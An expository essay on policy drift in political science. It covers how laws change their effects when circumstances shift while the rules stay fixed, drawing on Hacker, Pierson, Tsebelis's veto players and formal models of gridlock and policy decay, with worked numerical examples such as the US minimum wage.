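# Policy drift: how unchanged rules change their effects as the world moves

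## What policy drift is

Policy drift is political scientists' term for a change in the effects of a law or institution that occurs because its rules stay the same while circumstances change. The simplest case is a law that sets a fixed sum of money. Suppose a legislature grants disabled veterans 1,000 dollars a month and writes that figure into the statute, while prices rise by 3 percent a year. After ten years the payment buys what 744 dollars bought at the start, and after twenty-four years it buys slightly less than half of what it did originally. Nobody has amended the statute, no official has misread it, and every veteran still receives the full 1,000 dollars. Yet the benefit is worth about as much as if it had kept pace with prices and the legislature had then voted to halve it. The standard example is the United States federal minimum wage, which Congress never tied to inflation.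 Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) use it to introduce the idea in *Drift and conversion*.

Circumstances other than inflation can also change a policy's effects, though they are harder to measure. Families may come to face hardships that an old insurance program does not cover, or an industry may outgrow the agency that inspects it. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, treat all of these as drift, which they describe as "a substantial and recognizable change in effects" caused by a changed context while the formal rules and officials' interpretation of them stay the same.

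The effects of a policy can be written as E = f(R, A, C), where R is the text of the rules, A is the way officials and courts apply that text, and C is everything outside the policy that affects its results. An amendment or a repeal changes R and is usually called formal revision. Drift is a change in E that results from a change in C while R and A stay the same. How much E changes depends on how sensitive the policy is to its surroundings. A ban on a named poison may work the same way for a century, while a fixed payment starts to lose value as soon as prices rise. If the text contains a clause that raises the payment along with prices, its purchasing power does not drift.

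A payment that tracks prices may still drift by another measure, because it falls further behind what working people earn when wages grow faster than prices. So any claim that a policy has drifted needs to specify an effect and a starting date, and people who disagree about drift often disagree about one of those two. Drift can shrink or expand a policy's reach. Galvin and Hacker count American labor law and health care as cases where drift shrank it, and cash welfare and federal disability insurance as cases where drift expanded it.

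### The puzzle of the resilient welfare state

Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, developed the idea of policy drift in response to Paul Pierson's finding that there had been little retrenchment under governments that wanted to shrink the welfare state. Hacker thought this finding was correct but misleading. Pierson's 1994 book compared Britain under Margaret Thatcher with the United States under Ronald Reagan, and *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson 1996) extended the comparison to Germany and Sweden. Pierson defined retrenchment to include cuts in social spending, changes that pushed programs toward a minimal, last-resort model, and changes in the political environment that made either of these more likely later. He found that the basic structure of social policy had stayed comparatively stable, even though the urban and labor representatives who had traditionally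 backed it had lost much of their strength.

Pierson argues that cutting a program is politically harder than building one. A new program spreads its costs over many taxpayers and gives its recipients benefits they can see. Cuts fall on people who know exactly what they are losing, while the savings go to a public that barely notices them. Voters also react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain, and an established program has organized defenders. Politicians who want cuts therefore engage mostly in "blame avoidance rather than in credit claiming", in Pierson's words as quoted in an Independent Institute review.

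Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted that most American programs had survived, but he objected to using survival as the measure because counting enacted cuts misses changes that reach citizens in other ways. His main example was the failed health reform of the early 1990s. Private health coverage was shrinking and advocates campaigned for government to fill the gap, but a coalition of affected interests and conservatives defeated them. A tally of legislation would leave out this episode, even though it mattered a great deal to people who then went without insurance. Hacker compared the problem to an earlier debate about power. Scholars in the 1950s and 1960s had measured influence by who won observable decisions, and critics replied that much of power consists in keeping decisions from being made.

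Hacker proposed examining which risks programs protect people against. Social insurance spreads the cost of risks such as illness, unemployment or widowhood over a large population. Its coverage can change because a legislature rewrites the eligibility rules, because administrators apply them differently, or because the risks themselves change. Pierson's method was designed to detect only the first of these. Yet since the early 1970s, the earnings of less skilled men had fallen, part-time and temporary work had spread, divorce and single parenthood had become more common, and many women had moved into paid employment. Many programs still assumed a household that lived on one man's steady wage. Such a program can pay every valid claim in full and still cover a smaller share of the risks people face than it once did. Hacker called this "risk privatization" because individuals and families must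 bear the risks that are not covered.

This argument does not dispute Pierson's finding about legislation, but it explains something different. It is also harder to demonstrate, because enacted cuts are on the public record, while a shortfall in protection has to be measured against some standard. When Farrell summarized the argument in *Layering and Drift* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, readers raised this problem. One asked what the greater risk was being compared to, since the elderly had once been the poorest group in the country. Another brought up the Depression and wartime conscription. Hacker's own standard is the set of aims that a program embodied when it took shape after the Second World War, and he warned against assuming that a welfare state ought to adjust to every new risk. This standard works well for a program with a stated purpose, such as replacing lost wages,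 but less well for hazards that the founders never meant to insure, where one could fairly say either that the program now covers less or that it never covered the hazard. Hacker also conceded that good data on how benefit rules work in practice were a long way off. Pierson acknowledged some of the limits of his approach and later wrote about drift with Hacker.

### Veto players

George Tsebelis's idea of veto players is the most widely used explanation of why a legislature does not update a law that is losing its effect, even when many people mind. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change in the status quo. Constitutions create some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber. Others are parties in a governing coalition, any of which can bring down a bill by withholding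 its votes. In Greece, a new law needs only parliament's approval. In the United States, it needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a presidential veto (Tsebelis, 2000, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*).

A small example shows how this protects existing law. Suppose a statute fixes spending on a program at $30 million, the House would prefer $40 million, and the president would prefer $60 million. If each accepts any figure closer to its ideal than the current one, the House will accept anything between $30 million and $50 million, and the president anything between $30 million and $90 million. Only figures between $30 million and $50 million satisfy both, and Tsebelis calls this set of possible replacements the winset of the status quo. If a Senate must also agree, a replacement has to satisfy all three.

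- A Senate that wants 50 accepts anything from 30 to 70 and changes nothing. Because its ideal lies between those of the other two players, they "absorb" it, in Tsebelis's term, so merely counting veto players can mislead.
- A Senate that wants 32 will go no higher than 34, and only a token increase can pass.
- A Senate that wants 20 accepts no increase, the House and the president accept no decrease, and the law stays at 30. In that configuration any figure from 20 to 60 would be equally safe from replacement, a range known as the gridlock interval.

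The example also shows that the agenda setter, the actor who decides which proposal comes to a vote, gains more when a wider range of replacements can pass. If any figure between 30 and 50 can pass, a House that writes the bill will propose 40, and a president who writes it will propose just under 50. If only figures from 30 to 34 can pass, it hardly matters who writes the bill.

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, gives the general rule that large departures from existing law become impossible when there are many veto players, their preferences are far apart, and each is internally united. He calls this condition policy stability. His evidence includes legislation on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies, where countries with one or a few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many. Countries with many veto players passed more laws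 in total, but most were minor, so passing many laws does not show that a legislature can make large corrections. The absence of vetoes does not guarantee change, because a government may still leave the law alone for reasons of its own.

Tsebelis declines to say whether stability is good. Whether people want it depends on whether they like the status quo, and he adds that an outside shock can change the verdict. A jump in oil prices, for example, is a reason to act quickly in a country that imports oil and perhaps a reason to leave things alone in one that exports it. Hacker and Pierson are far less neutral in an article for *The American Prospect*, where they call gridlock corrosive because "things don't stay the same" when Congress cannot pass new laws. The two positions are closer than they sound, because they concern the stability of different things. Veto players can block changes to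 the text of a law, but not changes in prices, family structure or technology. Tsebelis is therefore explaining the stability of rules, which may go together with large changes in results.

### Four modes of change

Vetoes account for only one of the two obstacles Hacker considers. People who dislike a policy can try to replace it or work inside it and turn it to their own purposes. The difficulty of replacing it depends mainly on the political system, specifically its veto players, its parties, and how far apart they stand. The difficulty of redirecting it from within depends on the policy. A public pension follows a detailed formula that leaves clerks almost nothing to decide, while a tax break for workplace benefits lets an employer choose whether to offer any, which ones, and to whom. Strong supporters also make a policy harder to redirect, as the organized elderly do for Social Security,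 the American public pension. Combining the two obstacles gives Hacker's table of four modes, shown here with his own examples.

| | High barriers to internal conversion (little discretion, strong supporters) | Low barriers to internal conversion (much discretion, weak supporters) |
|---|---|---|
| **High barriers to formal change** | **Drift:** existing public social programs protect against a shrinking share of risks | **Conversion:** employers restructure the voluntary workplace benefits that government subsidizes |
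| **Low barriers to formal change** | **Layering:** Congress creates and expands tax subsidies for private retirement accounts | **Formal revision:** Congress overhauls cash welfare in 1996 |

Most people think of policy change as formal revision. Poor families who received cash welfare were few, scattered and politically weak, and they could not hold off a coalition for change once it had formed in Washington.

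Conversion, a concept Hacker took from Kathleen Thelen, means reinterpreting an existing rule or applying it differently so that it serves a new purpose. For example, employers could change the health and pension plans they offered without a vote in Congress, because the tax rules already left those decisions to them.

Layering changes how an old rule works by adding a new one beside it. Conservatives who could not dismantle Social Security used opportunities in the early 1980s, the late 1990s and the early 2000s to build up private accounts with tax advantages. On Farrell's reading, they hoped people would switch to these accounts and the case for Social Security would weaken.

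Drift belongs in the remaining cell because only C can change there. R stays fixed because formal change is hard, and A stays fixed because the policy leaves little discretion and has watchful defenders. In this setting, an opponent of Social Security can neither repeal the program nor quietly redirect it. But the program's supporters face the same vetoes when they try to update it, which suits the opponent if circumstances are moving in the opponent's favor. If either barrier were low, someone would probably change R or A instead, and the result would not be called drift.

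Each cell marks the conditions under which a mode is most likely, but the mode can occur under other conditions too. If a parliament with a single veto player forgets about a fixed sum for thirty years, the sum will still lose its value. One mode can also lead to another, since a program that has drifted far enough may lose the supporters who once protected it from conversion or repeal.

Cases don't sort as cleanly as the grid suggests, because whether a case is drift can depend on who counts as being inside the policy. In the text of his article, Hacker gives the changes in private workplace benefits as an example of drift, but his table lists employers' restructuring of those benefits under conversion. Both labels are defensible. If employers are seen as outsiders responding to a tax law, the change is drift, because the law and its official application stayed the same while circumstances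 changed. But employers can also be seen as running a publicly subsidized benefit system, and turning that system to new ends is conversion.

### Cases near the boundary

When an agency gives a vague statutory term a new meaning, the change is called conversion. Galvin and Hacker exclude it from drift because they require the interpretation to stay constant. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, for example, was aimed at business trusts and forbade combinations "in restraint of trade". As Hacker and his co-authors recount in their 2015 chapter, corporations persuaded federal courts that union organizing restrained trade too. This reinterpretation did not require any change in the economy. James Mahoney and Thelen, in a passage reproduced in *Gradual institutional change* (2013), expect most incremental change to occur in such "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement.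 Drift can occur when officials decline to reinterpret a rule. If a new product appears and escapes regulation because the agency keeps to its old reading, the policy has drifted even though neither the text nor its interpretation has changed.

A case that is harder to classify is an agency that has the power to update a rule but doesn't. No legislature is blocking the update, so the failure is internal. Galvin and Hacker cite Suzanne Mettler's work on this kind of deferred upkeep and call it a particularly drift-like type of conversion, acknowledging that drift and conversion overlap.

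Private parties can also find new uses for old wording. In *Winner-Take-All Politics*, Hacker and Pierson (2010) cite hedge-fund managers, who paid the low capital-gains rate on the fees they earned for investing other people's money. The tax agency's rules dated from a time when such funds were a minor part of the economy. Farrell's review of the book widens the term "drift" to cover actors who subvert a policy's intention by finding loopholes and ambiguities. This wider use is acceptable as long as the agency's reading stays constant and only taxpayers' behavior changes. Once the managers' lawyers win a new ruling, A has changed and the case should no longer be called drift.

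The inspectorate is an easier case. If 100 inspectors each make 100 visits a year, they can visit every plant in an industry of 10,000 annually. If the industry doubles and the staff does not, each plant is inspected only every second year. The safety standards have not changed, but a manager who ignores them runs half the risk of being caught in a given year. Galvin and Hacker count this failure of inspectors to keep up with what they regulate among the standard cases of drift. If a legislature instead halves the staff while the industry stays the same size, the inspection rate falls by the same amount, but this is not drift because the legislature openly decided to cut the budget. In practice the two are hard to separate, because legislatures usually vote on agency budgets every year, and it is hard to say whether a vote to repeat last year's figure is a decision or the absence of one.

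There remains the rule that loses its effect without anybody noticing. On this case the literature divides.

### Whether drift must be deliberate

Hacker wrote in 2004 that drift "may sometimes be wholly inadvertent", although he thought that much of what had happened to American social policy came from deliberate efforts to stop programs from being updated. On this view, one can identify a case of drift first and then investigate whether it was intended.

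Six years later he and Pierson defined the term much more narrowly, writing that drift "is not the same as simple inaction". Their definition has four requirements: changing circumstances must alter a policy's effects, policymakers must recognize the change, workable alternatives must be available and known, and the reasons for not adopting them must be "non-majoritarian", such as pressure from an intense minority or the use of a veto point. The 2015 chapter with Thelen gives a less detailed definition, in which drift happens when people deliberately hold rules in place while the context shifts. In 2020, Galvin and Hacker loosened the term again, writing that drift "does not require active blocking". It can also happen because supporters of an update lack the votes or because legislators spend their time on other things.

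Whether the erosion of the veterans' payment counts as drift depends on the definition. If a majority wants to raise the payment and a determined minority blocks the bill, all the definitions count the erosion as drift. If nobody has noticed the erosion, the 2004 definition includes it, and so does the 2020 definition if the change is large enough for an observer to recognize. The 2010 and 2015 definitions exclude it. If the legislature knows about the problem but never gets round to addressing it, the 2004 and 2020 definitions include the case, while the 2010 definition excludes it unless someone has used a veto to keep the matter off the schedule. A majority may also understand what inflation is doing and be content to let it continue. This is arguably the most cynical use of drift, and it fits the 2015 definition because it is deliberate. The 2010 definition excludes it because the legislature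 fails to act only because most of its members prefer not to.

The narrow definition is useful because almost every old statute fits the world less well than it did on the day it passed, and a term that covers all of them risks explaining nothing. Hacker and Pierson require recognition and a known alternative. They thereby limit the term to episodes in which someone exercised power, and they show historians what evidence to look for: warnings, draft bills, lobbying, and failed votes. But their definition also includes a cause. A scholar who has excluded every episode without an organized minority cannot then test whether organized minorities are responsible for most drift.

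Evidence of blocking, which the narrow definition requires, is also easier to find in some cases than in others. Galvin and Hacker note that blocking appeals to people with unpopular aims partly because it is hard to see and to trace to them. A sponsor who expects a veto may never introduce a bill, in which case the opponent wins without doing anything a historian could find in the record. The absence of visible blocking is therefore weak evidence that nobody prevented an update.

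For these reasons, the broad definition is the better one to work with. It defines drift as a change in a policy's effects caused by changed circumstances while the formal rules stay the same. Whether anyone intended the change is a separate question that needs its own evidence, and the answer can change over the life of a single rule. When Congress passed its 1974 pension law, hardly anyone noticed a clause that exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. Employers later found the clause valuable and fought to keep it. Under the narrow definition, drift could begin only with that fight, but by then many employers had already moved their workers into exempt plans.

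## Why blocked rules produce moving outcomes

Veto players explain why the text of a law can survive for decades. Where its effects end up also depends on how far outside changes can move them before legislators agree to respond, and on how much of that movement legislators then undo. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) presents a formal model of changes that help one side and hurt the other. Such changes leave the gridlock in place and let the outcome move. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) models changes that make a law work worse for everyone, which break the gridlock but give an advantage to whoever writes the bills.

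Both models describe an imaginary legislature. They show what follows from their assumptions and do not measure what any real legislature has done. The numbers in the worked examples were chosen for easy arithmetic.

### A law, the world and the outcome

In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the legislature chooses a policy p, a point on a left-to-right line, but people care about the outcome x. The outcome is x = p + ω, where ω (omega) is the state of the world. This is the simplest version of E = f(R, A, C), where p is the rule as officials carry it out, ω is the circumstances, and f adds them. If p stays at 0 while ω rises from 0 to 0.6, the outcome moves to 0.6 without a vote. The full model also has an agency that may adjust p, and its main result concerns when legislators would want to give an agency that power. Without the agency, p changes only when the legislature passes a bill.

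The legislature has many members, each with an ideal outcome, and a bill needs more than a simple majority. Only three members matter for the result. The median member, who has as many colleagues to her left as to her right, writes the bill. The other two are pivots, whose votes decide whether it passes. If a chamber of 100 requires 60 votes and its members are ordered from left to right, the pivots are the 41st and the 60th. If the 41st member dislikes a move to the right, the 40 members to her left dislike it even more, and their 41 votes are enough to stop it. The 60th member and the 40 to her right can stop a move to the left in the same way.

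The pivots make drift possible here. *Pivotal politics, partisan polarization, and policy predictability* points out that older models descended from the work of Duncan Black and Anthony Downs, in which policy follows the median voter, cannot explain gridlock or drift. A median voter who needed nobody else's consent would restore her preferred outcome every time changing conditions moved it.

### The gridlock interval

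The left pivot, the median and the right pivot have ideal outcomes l, m and r. If no bill passes, the existing law will produce outcome s. As in the earlier spending program example, each legislator accepts any bill whose outcome is closer to her ideal than s, and for now each considers only the coming period.

Suppose s lies between l and r. The right pivot accepts only outcomes between s and 2r − s, and the left pivot accepts only outcomes between 2l − s and s. These ranges do not overlap, so no bill can pass. The gridlock interval therefore runs from l to r, the ideal points of the two pivots.

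Now suppose the world has pushed s to the right of r. Both pivots would like to move left. The right pivot accepts anything between 2r − s and s, and the left pivot accepts all of that range too. The median then proposes the point in the range that she likes best, so the new outcome is

x = max{m, 2r − s}.

If s has fallen below l, the mirror image applies and the new outcome is min{m, 2l − s}.

In *Revolving Gridlock*, Brady and Volden apply the same reasoning to the United States Congress. Ending a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by prolonging debate, takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto in the Senate takes 67. Counting from the most liberal senator, the Senate's gridlock interval therefore runs from the 41st to the 67th under a conservative president and from the 34th to the 60th under a liberal one. If the president is more moderate than the senator whose vote would decide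 an override, the president's position marks that edge of the interval instead.

### How much of a shock the legislature corrects

Suppose the left pivot's ideal outcome is −1, the median's is 0 and the right pivot's is 1. The existing law initially produces the median's ideal, 0, but changing conditions then move the outcome to the right.

| Outcome after the shock | Outcomes the right pivot would accept | Outcome after any bill |
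|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 (no bill passes) |
| 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1 to 3 | 0 |

A shock that moves the outcome to 0.6 brings it closer to the right pivot's ideal of 1, so she would lose from any move back to the left. The left pivot would lose from any move further right, so the outcome stays at 0.6 as long as nothing else changes. If the shock moves the outcome to 1.8, it overshoots the right pivot's ideal by 0.8. She will then accept any outcome down to 0.2, which is just as far below her ideal, so the median can pull the outcome back to 0.2. At 3, the right pivot would accept an outcome as low as −1, so the median can bring it all the way back to 0. In this example, a shock of 0.6 does the median more lasting harm than a shock of 3.

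These figures agree with the equilibria in the paper. Callander and Krehbiel prove that when no shock can push the outcome out of the gridlock interval, the statute stays fixed in both periods of their two-period model while the outcome moves. The figures for larger shocks follow their rule for a single round of lawmaking, which also applies to the final round of the two-period model.

The formula is best read as an upper limit on what the median member can get. In 1989 the American minimum wage was $3.35 an hour and had lost a good deal of purchasing power. Brady and Volden put the preferred wage of the legislator who could sustain or break a veto at $4.00, so this legislator would have accepted up to $4.65 rather than keep $3.35. The median member wanted more than that, so the formula gives $4.65. The Senate voted for $4.55, President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill, and Congress settled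 for the $4.25 he had offered. The new wage fell between $4.00 and $4.65, as the theory predicted, but within that range Bush, who was ready to use the veto, got a better bargain than the median member did.

Gradual change produces a different pattern. Suppose ω rises by 0.2 each period and the legislature meets at the end of each one. The outcome climbs through the interval for five periods without a bill and reaches the right pivot's ideal of 1. After the sixth period it is 1.2, and the legislature pulls it back to 0.8. This then repeats every two periods, so the outcome keeps moving between 0.8 and 1.2, around the ideal point of the pivot whom the drift favors, and never comes near the median's. Callander and Krehbiel instead assume that legislators see each change and act before anyone feels it. People in this cycle would then experience only 0.8 and 1.0, because the legislature would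 prevent each rise to 1.2.

The chamber amends the law every second period. Each amendment moves policy to the left and passes with the support of both pivots, but it only offsets the drift since the last one. If ω rose in smaller steps, the swings would shrink and the outcome would settle almost exactly at 1. Slow drift in one direction therefore gives the favored pivot nearly everything she wants, while a sudden large shock returns control to the median.

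### Speed and delay

Fast change is not necessarily safer, because real legislatures, unlike the one in the model, take time to notice a problem, draft a bill and put it into force. Suppose the outcome moves at a constant speed v, and a new law takes effect a time T after the pivots can first agree. Agreement becomes possible when the outcome passes r, so by the time the law takes effect, the outcome has moved v × T beyond r.

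The results below are for the same three ideal points and a two-year delay, assuming the drafters correctly design the new law for conditions on the day it takes effect.

| Speed per year | Outcome just before the new law | Outcome just after it | Average outcome over a full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

As the speed of change rises from 0.2 to 0.5, each correction goes from partial to complete. The peak error also rises, which cancels the gain and keeps the average outcome at the right pivot's ideal. Above 0.5, corrections cannot become more complete because the median will not move policy past her own ideal, but the error before each correction keeps growing. The average outcome therefore gets worse for everyone, including the right pivot. A legislature facing fast change may pass sweeping corrections and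 still spend most of its time further from its median's ideal than one facing slow change.

The peak depends on the product of speed and delay, so doubling the speed while halving the delay leaves it unchanged. The result also depends on how well the bill fits conditions when it takes effect. If legislators write it for conditions at the time of drafting and it takes effect a year later, the law starts out wrong by a year's drift.

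A right pivot who foresaw the overshoot would agree to start work before the outcome reached 1, so that the new law arrived on time. But she would have no reason to let it arrive earlier, as the median would like, while drift was still moving the outcome toward her ideal.

### Why legislators do not settle the matter in advance

Legislators who know that the world will change, but not in which direction, could all gain by promising to reverse the effect on outcomes. Callander and Krehbiel give each legislator a loss equal to the square of the distance between the outcome and her ideal, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Suppose the outcome is 0 today and a shock will move it next period to 0.6 or −0.6, with equal probability. If legislators do nothing, the left pivot, whose ideal is −1, expects a loss of ½(1.6²) + ½(0.4²) = 1.36, compared with 1 if the outcome stayed at 0. The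 right pivot's figures are the same, and the median's expected loss rises from 0 to 0.36. If the legislature could commit to restoring 0, each of the three would have an expected loss 0.36 lower.

The promise fails as soon as the shock arrives. If the outcome moves to 0.6, the right pivot's loss falls to 0.16, and keeping the promise would raise it back to 1. She refuses, and because her consent is necessary, the outcome stays at 0.6. If the shock goes the other way, the left pivot refuses. The voting rule that protects each of them from bad bills also prevents a bargain that would benefit both, because one legislature cannot bind the votes of the next.

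Thinking ahead can make rules even harder to change, because today's law becomes the default in tomorrow's negotiation. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) models two players who choose repeatedly between two alternatives. Their preferences shift each period, and the last agreement stays in force until both accept a change. In equilibrium, each player gives up some benefit now to hold a better default later. Players with nearly identical preferences can then vote as if they strongly disagreed, and if they care enough about the future, policy may stop responding to circumstances altogether.

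UC3M's plain-language account of this research, *Polarization and policy change in pluralistic institutions*, uses taxation as an example. In a fiscal crisis, both parties may want a temporary tax increase. But the party that normally prefers lower taxes knows its rival will refuse to reverse the increase once the crisis has passed. So if the crisis is not too pressing, that party may veto an increase it would otherwise welcome.

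The same thing can happen with the ideal points −1, 0 and 1. Suppose a shock pushes the outcome to 1.2 and everyone knows it will last only one period. A bill changing p from 0 to −0.2 would give the right pivot an outcome of exactly 1 today. But once the shock passed, the outcome would be −0.2 instead of 0, and the left pivot would block any attempt to move it back. The right pivot gains 0.04 now and loses 0.44 in every later period, so she votes against the bill. Even if she cares about only one later period and weighs it equally with the present, she will refuse every correction until the temporary outcome passes 2, so her expectations move the edge of the gridlock interval from 1 to 2.

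This qualifies the finding that large shocks bring full correction. Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, find that strategic voting of this kind grows stronger as the policy environment becomes more volatile, as the rules require wider consensus, and as legislators expect their successors to be more polarized. They conclude that earlier models understate how much inertia checks and balances create. But legislators vote this way because they fear that conditions will reverse. If the right pivot believes that the shock to 1.2 is permanent, her veto only preserves an outcome of 1.2. One-way changes such as inflation should therefore provoke less of this resistance than changes that come and go, and a legislature's response may depend on which kind its members think they face.

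### When change harms everyone

Callander and Martin point out that Congress has enacted more than 20,000 statutes since 1789 and still passes several hundred in each two-year Congress. Some are ceremonial, but many make substantive changes to existing laws. If no bill can move a law inside the gridlock interval, Congress should have run out of laws to change long ago. Elections do not seem to explain the continued lawmaking, because the interval usually moves only a little from one election to the next, and its movements do not track legislative activity.

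Callander and Martin's explanation is policy decay, in which a rule fits the world less and less well, harming all sides. They describe each policy by its position x and its quality q. Position runs from left to right and divides legislators as before. Quality measures how well the policy works, and everyone prefers more of it. The best possible quality is 0, and decay makes q negative. Drift instead changes x, so one side's loss matches another's gain.

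A proposer, such as a congressional majority, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a voter, such as the president. The voter's utility is −x² + q, where x is the law's position and q is its quality, so her ideal position is 0. The proposer's utility is −(x − 1)² + q, so his ideal position is 1. The law starts at position 0 with perfect quality, and its quality falls by 0.09 each round unless they pass a repair.

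Without decay the law would never move, since every position from 0 to 1 lies in the gridlock interval. With decay, rejecting the first offer leaves the voter with a utility of −0.09. A fully repaired law at position 0.3 also gives her −0.3² = −0.09. The proposer therefore offers to repair the law and move it to 0.3, and the voter, who has nothing to gain by refusing, accepts. In the second round she starts from 0.3 and faces another 0.09 of decay, so she will go as far as the square root of 0.18, about 0.42. The third round takes the law to 0.52. In general, the position after t rounds is

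x = min{√(0.09t), 1}.

The steps get smaller because each further move hurts the voter more. By the eleventh round the law is within 0.01 of the proposer's ideal, and it reaches that ideal in the twelfth. After that, the proposer and the voter keep passing bills that repair the law without moving it.

Decay hurts the proposer too, but he ends up better off than he would in a world without change, where the law would stay at 0 and his utility at −1 indefinitely. He gains because he decides what comes attached to the repair. The voter must always choose between letting the law fail and accepting a working law that is a little further from what she wants. Because the legislature repairs the law before the damage takes hold, nobody outside the negotiation would see why she makes concessions. A president, for example, would appear to give ground to Congress on bill after bill.

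The voter in this example looks only at the present round, but a far-sighted voter would do no better. Callander and Martin prove that both follow the same path when quality is simply added into the voter's utility, as it is here. If she rejects the first offer, she faces 0.18 of decay in the next round and will then accept 0.42 in a single step. She also cannot credibly threaten to hold out forever, because after about eleven rounds the accumulated damage would be worse for her than the proposer's ideal law, and the proposer knows she would give in.

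Over the first eleven rounds, a well-maintained law fixed at 0.73 would be better for both players than the path the voter actually follows. Her loss would be slightly smaller, and the proposer's average loss would fall by nearly half. But once she had agreed to 0.73, the proposer could use the next round of decay to demand 0.79. Like the promise to undo drift, this bargain fails because it depends on the restraint of the person who would benefit from breaking it.

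Fear of further demands can also stop an improvement. Suppose a new design for the law would work much better than any alternative but is closer to the proposer's ideal. A short-sighted voter would accept it, but a far-sighted one may refuse because the law will keep decaying and the proposer will make further demands from the new position. Callander and Martin show that this can happen even when the far-sighted voter prefers the new design, taken by itself, to her own ideal without any decay.

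### Slow decay and sudden crises

Continuous repair is implausible as an account of what legislatures do, and Callander and Martin say that the result "should not be taken as a positive description of practice". Their benchmark produces too much legislation, and they then ask what would slow it down.

One obstacle is the time and effort that making a proposal can take. A proposer who faces this burden waits until enough decay has accumulated to win him a concession worth the trouble. The law then changes in larger and less frequent steps, with periods of visible damage between them. If the burden is heavy enough, he waits until he can reach his ideal in a single step.

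The other obstacle is unequal information. Agencies that run a program usually see its problems before legislators do. If the voter is the president, she may therefore know how much damage has occurred while the proposer doesn't. The proposer then has to guess how much he can ask for.

Suppose each round brings decay of either 0.01 or 0.25, with equal probability, and both players consider only the current round. From a starting position of 0, the voter will always accept a move to 0.1, which gives the proposer a utility of −0.81. She will accept a move to 0.5 only if the decay is large. Proposing 0.5 therefore gives the proposer −0.25 half the time and −1.01 the other half, an average of −0.63, so he proposes 0.5. The voter accepts if the decay is large, and they repair the law at once, but she refuses if the decay is small, and it remains.

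In the next round the proposer knows about the leftover 0.01 but not the new decay, and the gamble is still worth taking. After four small doses of decay in a row, the damage reaches 0.04, and he settles for the roughly 0.22 he can now get with certainty. The damage accumulates because each dose is too small to make the voter accept an ambitious offer, and it stops when the total is large enough to make a modest offer worthwhile.

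The full equilibrium, in which both players look ahead, has no simple formula, but it has the same features. The voter accepts a proposal only if the new decay exceeds a threshold, and she becomes less likely to reject as past damage builds up. The players respond immediately to a sudden crisis but may let a slow one get worse. The voter benefits from her private knowledge because the proposer, being uncertain, moderates his demands. The proposer bears the losses from delay. Once the law reaches his ideal, the two no longer disagree and repairs become routine.

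Whether decay accumulates depends partly on who learns of it first. If the proposer sees the decay before the voter does, he will be tempted to exaggerate it to win a larger concession, so the voter will not treat his offer as evidence of the damage. In the only equilibrium Callander and Martin find, he makes the same offer whatever the true damage, the voter always accepts, and decay does not accumulate. Early warning helps keep a law in repair if it reaches the proposer, but can hinder repair if it reaches only the voter, who holds the veto.

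Electoral competition is another reason damage can persist. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) adds parties to the model. In this version, a minority may block a repair to gain an advantage at the next election, even when everyone knows exactly what is wrong and agrees that something must be done.

### The minimum wage and the motor car

Callander and Martin illustrate the difference between drift and decay with two American cases. When inflation erodes the minimum wage, low-wage workers lose and their employers gain, so legislators who represent employers can benefit them by blocking an increase. When cars filled city streets in the early twentieth century, under traffic rules written before anyone expected them, thousands of children died. Drivers, pedestrians and officials all agreed that the rules needed updating. Many updates would have reduced the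 deaths, but cities adopted one that favored drivers over pedestrians, in line with the balance of political power at the time.

In the minimum wage case, the opposing sides had no shared interests, and the law did not change. In the traffic case, shared interests produced new laws, and the conflict shifted to what those laws would contain. Whether a legislature acts is therefore a poor guide to who is winning, because people can lose when nothing passes and also when they need a law so badly that they accept another side's terms.

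The same cause can produce either drift or decay. Callander and Martin treat inflation's erosion of the minimum wage as drift, but its erosion of retirement benefits as decay. The difference is whether somebody with a veto gains from the change. Even a distributive change creates no gridlock if no pivotal legislator sides with the people who profit from it.

Most real changes probably both favor one side and do some harm to everyone, and the two models can be combined to cover such cases. In the earlier example, with ideal points at −1, 0 and 1, the shock left the outcome stuck at 0.6. If the same shock also does damage worth 0.2 to everyone, the right pivot's loss under the existing law is 0.4² + 0.2 = 0.36. She will accept a new law that repairs the damage and sets the outcome at 0.4, where her loss is also 0.36, so the median can recover a third of the lost ground. The shared damage would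 have to reach 0.84 to return the outcome all the way to 0. A one-sided shift that also does a little shared harm is therefore partly corrected, and the correction grows with the harm to the winners.

### What the models hold fixed

In both models, legislators may be unsure what the world will look like next period, or one may learn of a change before the other, but they all know what a new law will do once they pass it. Brady and Volden describe a Congress that is much less certain of this. During the minimum wage debate of 1988, the San Francisco Federal Reserve reported that an increase could raise inflation noticeably, and several studies claimed that it could eliminate up to a million jobs. With the economy doing well, leaders preferred not to take the risk. Brady and Volden add that uncertainty can instead favor change when the public thinks things can hardly get worse. In the example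 of the shock to 1.8, if a new law could land 0.5 to either side of its target, a right pivot with squared losses would accept a target no further left than about 0.38, instead of 0.2. The difference between these limits would grow if the technology or market were so new that nobody could predict the effect of regulating it.

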